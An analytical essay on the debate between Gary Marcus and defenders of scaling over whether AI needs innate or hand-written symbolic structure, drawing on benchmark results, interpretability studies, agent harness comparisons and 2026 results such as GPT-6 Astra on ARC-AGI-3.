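In January 2020, the month Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, Marcus drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of model. He gave OpenAI's GPT-2 simple sentences to complete. It gave five as the total when someone put two trophies on a table and added another, and it gave fluent Creole as the language of someone who grew up in Mykonos. Marcus called GPT-2 "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis, and so far it has failed". He argued that empiricism had been given every advantage in data and compute, and that the resulting knowledge was still superficial and unreliable.

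The blogger Scott Alexander replied in 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, that larger models kept fixing the errors Marcus found. He gave an advanced version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked them. He also tried similar prompts, in case OpenAI had patched the published ones. He then gave it six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, from an article by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and it scored 4.5. Later, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 got 15 of Marcus's problems right.

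These counts are small, and Alexander did the marking himself. The prompts were also selected because a model had failed them, so even the same model might have done better on a second attempt. And the second retest compared two versions of GPT-3, so the improvement may reflect better training as much as size. Still, Marcus had offered these errors as evidence that this approach was failing, and they went away without anyone adding symbols or a theory of objects.

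In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but saw no reason to think the underlying problem, a lack of cognitive models of the world, had gone away. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures of reasoning in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined the bet in a second Astral Codex Ten post because he expected them to succeed.

Alexander objected to inferring from a model's mistakes that it lacks the machinery for reasoning, since nobody infers this from a child's mistakes. He asked a five-year-old some of the same questions, and the child got 73 percent right to GPT-3's 63 percent. GPT-2 was also about 100,000 times smaller than a brain, by a comparison that Alexander himself called irresponsible. He thought the odds that scaling alone would be enough were close to even, and asked how Marcus could have ruled it out.

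Alexander is right that GPT-2's failures can't show that the method fails at every size, particularly when the next size up does better. But the successes don't prove empiricism either. A system might answer correctly because it has a good model of the world, or because it has seen so much text that few questions are unfamiliar. Lists of prompts can't easily distinguish these explanations, and the bet Marcus proposed couldn't have either, since almost any imperfect system would have lost it.

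### Did pure scaling fail?

By February 2025, Marcus thought events had vindicated him. OpenAI still had no GPT-5, and had implied that bigger clusters and more data alone wouldn't produce it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said scaling laws weren't physical laws. Elon Musk's Grok 3 had used 15 times the compute of Grok 2, yet it reported an earthquake in Montana that hadn't happened and couldn't label the parts of a bicycle.

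The Grok comparison doesn't show that the scaling law had broken. If the 2020 exponent held, 15 times the compute would lower the loss by only about 13 percent, so a modest improvement with many errors left over is roughly what the law predicts. The result does count against the expectation that one more large cluster would produce general intelligence, which was Marcus's main target.

Marcus expected the newer approach of letting models reason for longer before answering to help for a while on some problems. But he noted that companies were demonstrating it on mathematics and programming, where they could generate large amounts of verified data, and he doubted it would work well in the open-ended real world. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, written at the end of 2025, he declared the campaign won and called for neurosymbolic AI, world models and causality.

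The following year brought evidence against the idea that progress had run out. Amodei said early in 2026 that pre-training was still producing gains, and by the autumn AI systems were proving famous conjectures in mathematics. None of those systems relied on pre-training alone, so the narrowest version of Marcus's claim still holds. But that version doesn't contradict Amodei's hypothesis, because his list always allowed for other objective functions, and in 2026 he named RL as one of them.

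Marcus's doubt about verified domains has held up better. Mathematics is the clearest case of a field where a computer can check the answer. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics problems reliably improved performance in mathematics, but on many other tasks the same training data improved one model and worsened another. Amodei told Patel that training on checkable tasks already generalized substantially to others, and that broader training would increase this, as broader text had done for GPT-2. But he also said that his one bit of fundamental uncertainty was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Cheng and colleagues used models with 12 and 14 billion weights and a narrow set of problems, so their result doesn't show what would happen with the much broader training he has in mind.

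### Why people need fewer words

The nativist's best evidence may be how little data people need. Amodei estimated in 2023 that a person sees hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, while models train on hundreds of billions to trillions. He put the gap at three to four orders of magnitude, even though the models were two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the brain, comparing parameters with synapses. He called this a remaining mystery and suggested that images might supply much of what people learn. Kaplan and colleagues found that bigger models learn more from the same amount of data, but did not compare them with people.

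In 2026 Amodei offered another explanation. People get many of their priors from evolution, so he placed pre-training somewhere between evolution and human learning, rather than comparing it to a childhood. On this view, the trillions of words used in pre-training give a model priors that people inherit. He placed in-context learning, in which a model learns from the text in front of it without any change to its weights, between long-term and short-term human learning.

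However, anyone who gives this explanation accepts much of the nativist account of people. In Marcus's formula, whatever evolution supplies counts as innate. It isn't learned in this sense, because no individual goes through evolution. If evolution is part of the reason a child needs few words, then the child starts with substantial innate machinery. Amodei agrees that the brain isn't a blank slate. He and Marcus disagree about whether engineers have to supply the equivalent or a network can acquire it from enough data. The analogy is also loose, because pre-training stores huge numbers of particular facts, such as the names of cities, which no genome contains.

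Alexander used evolution to argue for scaling. Humans and chimpanzees separated roughly five million years ago, which he thought was long enough to enlarge a brain but too short to invent a fundamentally new design. He also argued that when part of a brain dies, another part can often take over, so whatever evolution hard-codes may be helpful but not strictly necessary. His evolutionary argument is stronger against a special organ for reasoning than against Marcus's list, since chimpanzees could share much of what Marcus lists.

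Vision research shows how data can replace built-in knowledge. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut pictures into square patches and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. Apart from the patches, the network had almost no built-in knowledge of how images are laid out, whereas convolutional networks have more of it in their design. When trained on 1.3 million images, the transformer did worse than convolutional networks of comparable size. With about 300 million, it came out slightly ahead, with 88.6 percent accuracy on a standard test against 87.5, and used less compute. It had also learned which patches were near each other. The convolutional design helped a lot when data was scarce but very little when it was plentiful. This favors Amodei where data is abundant and Marcus where it is scarce, as Amodei himself says it is in robotics.

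In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) gave a network better priors without changing its design. They generated many artificial languages from a symbolic model that defines which languages are more likely than others. They then trained the network on one language after another, adjusting its starting weights after each so that it would learn the next one faster. Adjusting the starting weights is analogous to evolution, and learning a single language is analogous to childhood. The trained network could learn a new artificial language from a few examples, as the symbolic model can, and could also learn aspects of English grammar from ordinary sentences. It contains no explicit rules, so a strong prior doesn't have to take the form of symbols inside the learner, although people had to write the symbolic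 model that the prior came from.

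## Is the structure in today's systems learned or written by hand?

Arguments about symbols in AI often conflate three claims. The first is that structure must be innate. The second is that a capable system must use symbols somewhere, whether it started with them or learned them. The third is that programmers must write the symbolic part. A network that learned to handle variables from examples, for instance, would support the second claim but count against the first.

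Marcus's most consistent position, from *The Algebraic Mind* in 2001 to his four-step program of 2020, is that symbols are necessary. Other researchers cite the 2001 book for the view that the symbols must be innate, but in 2018 he called it an open question whether machines would need what infants may be born with. He is pleased when programmers write the symbols, but he doesn't seem to require it. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he wrote that he would like a general-purpose system that could work out for itself what each occasion needs.

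### A network that learned to use variables

The best evidence for learned symbols comes from a puzzle that Marcus gave to infants. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3-70B, an open language model with 70 billion weights, on ABA and ABB patterns like the "la ta ta" of the 1999 experiment. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made of random English tokens so that knowing which words usually go together was no help. The model finished the pattern correctly 95 percent of the time.

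Yang and colleagues investigated how the model did this by copying internal activity from one run into another. For example, "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat" both end in "cat", but the first is ABA and the second is ABB. If part of the network records only the word, copying its activity changes nothing, but if it records the word's role in the pattern, the model should switch to the other rule.

Tests of this kind picked out three groups of attention heads:

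- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens in an example and mark each one by its role, A or B.
- In middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict which role comes next.
- In late layers, retrieval heads look up which token has that role in the unfinished example.

This is close to the variables, values, bindings and operations that Marcus said a person needs to learn f(x) = x. When Yang and colleagues switched off the heads they had identified, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had the same effect only when almost none were left.

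The variables aren't perfectly abstract, since the heads also carry some information about the particular tokens. The experiment covered only one model and one very simple kind of rule, so it doesn't show that models use the same mechanism when they write proofs. Yang and colleagues seem right to conclude that their results conflict with the claim that networks need innate symbols, but support the older claim that abstract reasoning needs symbols of some kind.

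Meta's engineers didn't write these heads, but they did choose to build Llama as a transformer, which is good at comparing items and at using one item to look up another. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested whether that choice matters. They trained small networks from scratch on a similar task, then swapped the internal signal for role A with the one for role B and counted how often the answer flipped to match. It almost never flipped after training on 200 examples, but always did after 100,000. It also never flipped with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, but did nearly 100 percent of the time with 500 or more.

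The architecture made much less difference. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer one at a time, and the flip rate stayed at 90 percent or above. Even a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, reached 100 percent but needed about twice as many training steps.

Marcus's network that couldn't copy odd numbers was also a multilayer perceptron, so this result bears on his argument. In one test, Li and Webb trained networks on tokens that had appeared only in role A or only in role B, then reversed the roles. Perceptrons with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but those with 10,000 made no mistakes. However, these perceptrons had some built-in structure. They looked up every token in a single table, whatever its position, and used the same table to produce the answer, whereas Marcus's network had to learn each position separately. The experiment is good evidence that symbols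 needn't be innate, but it doesn't show that a network can manage with no built-in structure. The small networks also developed symbol abstraction heads, as Llama does, but applied the rule in a different way.

The training data may supply some of the structure. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks undermine the old inference that people must have symbols in their heads to do what they do. But they point out that these networks usually learn from data that symbolic systems generated. In their view, symbols describe the problem that a mind has to solve, and a neural network may be how the mind solves it. They add that models trained on as few words as people need are much less impressive, so we can infer little from a language model that learns symbols about whether a child has to learn them.

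### Learning physics from video

Objects are on Marcus's list and are central to Spelke's theory of core knowledge. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, including LeCun, 2025) tests whether a network can learn about objects by watching videos. The model, V-JEPA, trains by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. It predicts an abstract summary of each hidden part rather than its pixels, and it learns the format of that summary during training.

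The test came from research on infants, who tend to look longer at impossible events. Garrido and colleagues showed V-JEPA pairs of nearly identical clips, one of which showed something impossible, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. They measured surprise as the distance between the model's prediction and what appeared. Surprise was higher for the impossible clip in 98 percent of pairs on a benchmark called IntPhys, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel, which Marcus helped create. Guessing would give 50 percent. A version trained on only 128 hours of video scored above 70 percent on the IntPhys properties.

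Garrido and colleagues concluded that core knowledge doesn't need to be hardwired. But V-JEPA was close to chance on collisions and on solidity, the basic principle that one object can't pass through another. Its designers built in no knowledge of objects, but they did choose what kind of thing it would predict, and that choice mattered. A model that predicted pixels, and language models that could take video as input, did barely better than untrained networks.

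The 98 percent didn't carry over to *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder test with more realistic scenes that several of the same researchers helped build. V-JEPA and its successor both scored close to chance on it, while people score 96 percent. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested four video models on IntPhys 2. The models scored between 50 and 54 percent, even though one had trained on more than 1.7 million hours of footage. Another, which the researchers had trained on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, scored 50 percent.

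Su and colleagues don't conclude that knowledge of physics must be innate. Their recordings cover far less than a child sees and omit the child's own movements, which may be how children learn what objects do. But the case for learned structure is clearly weaker for objects than for variables.

### Claude Code and its harness

Marcus's favorite recent example of hand-written structure is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. After its source code leaked, Marcus pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a 3,167-line file at its center, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. Much of the file is a big set of if-then rules, which he thought the founders of symbolic AI would have recognized at once. He argued that Claude Code is better "because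 it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

If that is right, Amodei's own company has refuted his hypothesis. But the file shows only that Claude Code contains a lot of symbolic code, which is also true of ordinary software such as web browsers. Measuring what the code contributes requires keeping the model fixed and changing the harness.

Such comparisons show that a harness can matter a great deal. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) reports results for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a test of work at a computer's command line. The model scored 58.0 percent in the Claude Code harness, 74.7 percent in Terminus-KIRA and 81.8 percent in ForgeCode. These results support Marcus's general point about the value of the surrounding software, but they fit poorly with his example, Claude Code, which had the lowest score of the three.

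The evaluation group METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over standard harnesses either. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Code beat a standard harness called ReAct in 50.7 percent of statistical resamples, or about half, when both ran Opus 4.5. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's usual harness in only 14.5 percent of resamples. More work on a harness doesn't reliably help either. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study of 35 successive releases of the agent Qwen Code, all running the same model. The share of programming tasks it solved ranged from 23 to 39 percent, with no significant upward trend.

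Marcus has a stronger case in robotics. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems that controlled a simulated robot arm to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack one piece at a time and never puts a larger piece on a smaller one. One system, π0, is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The other, a hybrid, planned its moves with symbols and carried them out with neural networks. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95 percent of the time and the best version of π0 succeeded 34 percent. With four blocks, which were new to both systems, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time and π0 failed every time. According to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, training the hybrid took 34 minutes, compared with more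 than a day and a half for π0, and used 1 percent as much energy.

The hybrid's structure is partly written by hand and partly learned. People wrote the planner, an existing general-purpose program. But the system learned the rules of the task, with some human labelling, from 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, none of which showed a solved puzzle. π0 had 300 demonstrations, many of them complete solutions.

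Planning can't explain the whole gap. Duggan and colleagues gave one version of π0 correct plans, and it still failed with four blocks, so it must also have been worse at carrying out the moves. Few tasks suit a symbolic planner as well as this one, and Marcus concedes that the system is purpose-built.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A defender of scaling might also reply that even a good harness does little with a weak model. None of the comparisons above tests this, but the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 offers a partial test. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, designed the games to require only core knowledge, and people can solve all of them. Earlier models hardly scored at all. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18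 percent for Opus 4.7.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
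|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affects Astra's score. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the standard harness. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 with the standard one.

The model matters at least as much as the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent in the standard harness, so changing only the model added about 55 points. TNW also notes that many reports compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, which conflates the effects of the model and the harness.

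A better harness does help a weaker model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* examines why Sol had done so badly on these games when it could finish commercial ones. But tripling 7.8 percent would still give only about 23 percent. A result from December is harder for defenders of scaling to explain. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, using an open-source system that can run offline and so doesn't depend on a commercial model such as Astra. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test. The competition's conditions differed from Astra's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but clever design can apparently make up for a good deal of scale on this benchmark.

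Marcus was more interested in how Astra played. Astra invented a compact notation for each game in its notes. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step refers to a colored mechanism. Other notes recorded the player's coordinates, what it was carrying and which way it faced. A third harness let Astra run code, and it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, added rules for combat, modeled the moving patrols and wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize also found that, with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

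Marcus had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates them. He has a point, since Astra's notes resemble the cognitive models he asked for in 2020.

Defenders of scaling can also cite this result. No programmer wrote the notation, and neither main harness contains the rules of any game. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and Amodei's list includes the first two. If a network invents symbols when a task requires them, engineers have less reason to build them in. Astra therefore supports Marcus's claim that systems need symbols, but makes it less plausible that programmers must write them.

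The evidence has gaps for both sides. In the standard harness, where Astra scored lower, it remembers things through visible notes. In the adapter, where it did best, much of its reasoning is hidden even from ARC Prize, so it is hardest to tell there whether Astra relied on symbols. OpenAI also hasn't shown how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from new methods. Marcus said that the key question was how robust the ability is, and that he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize similarly cautions that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals.

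### The October proofs

Mathematics raises the same question about hand-written symbols. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results from an internal model. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes several, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Some of the results, including this proof, came with a certificate from Lean, a proof checker. Lean is symbolic software in the classical sense, because people wrote it and it accepts a proof only if every step follows from explicit rules.

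The next day, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about its method. He asked about the failure rate, the training data, and whether the model had written each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or had gone back and forth with Lean. He wrote that the system might be a real step toward general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where a computer can check the answers.

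How Lean was used matters to this debate. If it only checked finished proofs, it gave mathematicians confidence in the results but didn't help find them. If the model used it while searching for proofs, the working system was a hybrid of the kind Marcus favors. If OpenAI used it to reward correct proofs during training, it was part of the objective function. Marcus would still call that neurosymbolic, but it also fits Amodei's hypothesis, which requires an objective that can scale, whether or not the software that computes it is symbolic.

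Lean would not have supplied the ideas in any of these roles, because a proof checker can reject a bad construction but doesn't propose good ones. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward proving the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof invents a "completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction. This doesn't settle Marcus's worry about whether the ability to invent such a construction carries over to tasks that a computer can't check.

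### The bet with Miles Brundage

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet on that question with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and writing a Pulitzer-caliber book. On September 3, 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

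At least two of the tasks now look closer than that suggests. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence for this, and OpenAI cites a demonstration in which the weaker Sol beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after its training data ended. But these games are turn-based, and "almost any" game covers much more than that. The other task is to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The October release included Lean versions of some very difficult proofs, but those proofs were OpenAI's own, and many of the 372 results may still lack a Lean version.

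The literary tasks are further from a clear verdict, because no program can check whether a book deserves a Pulitzer.
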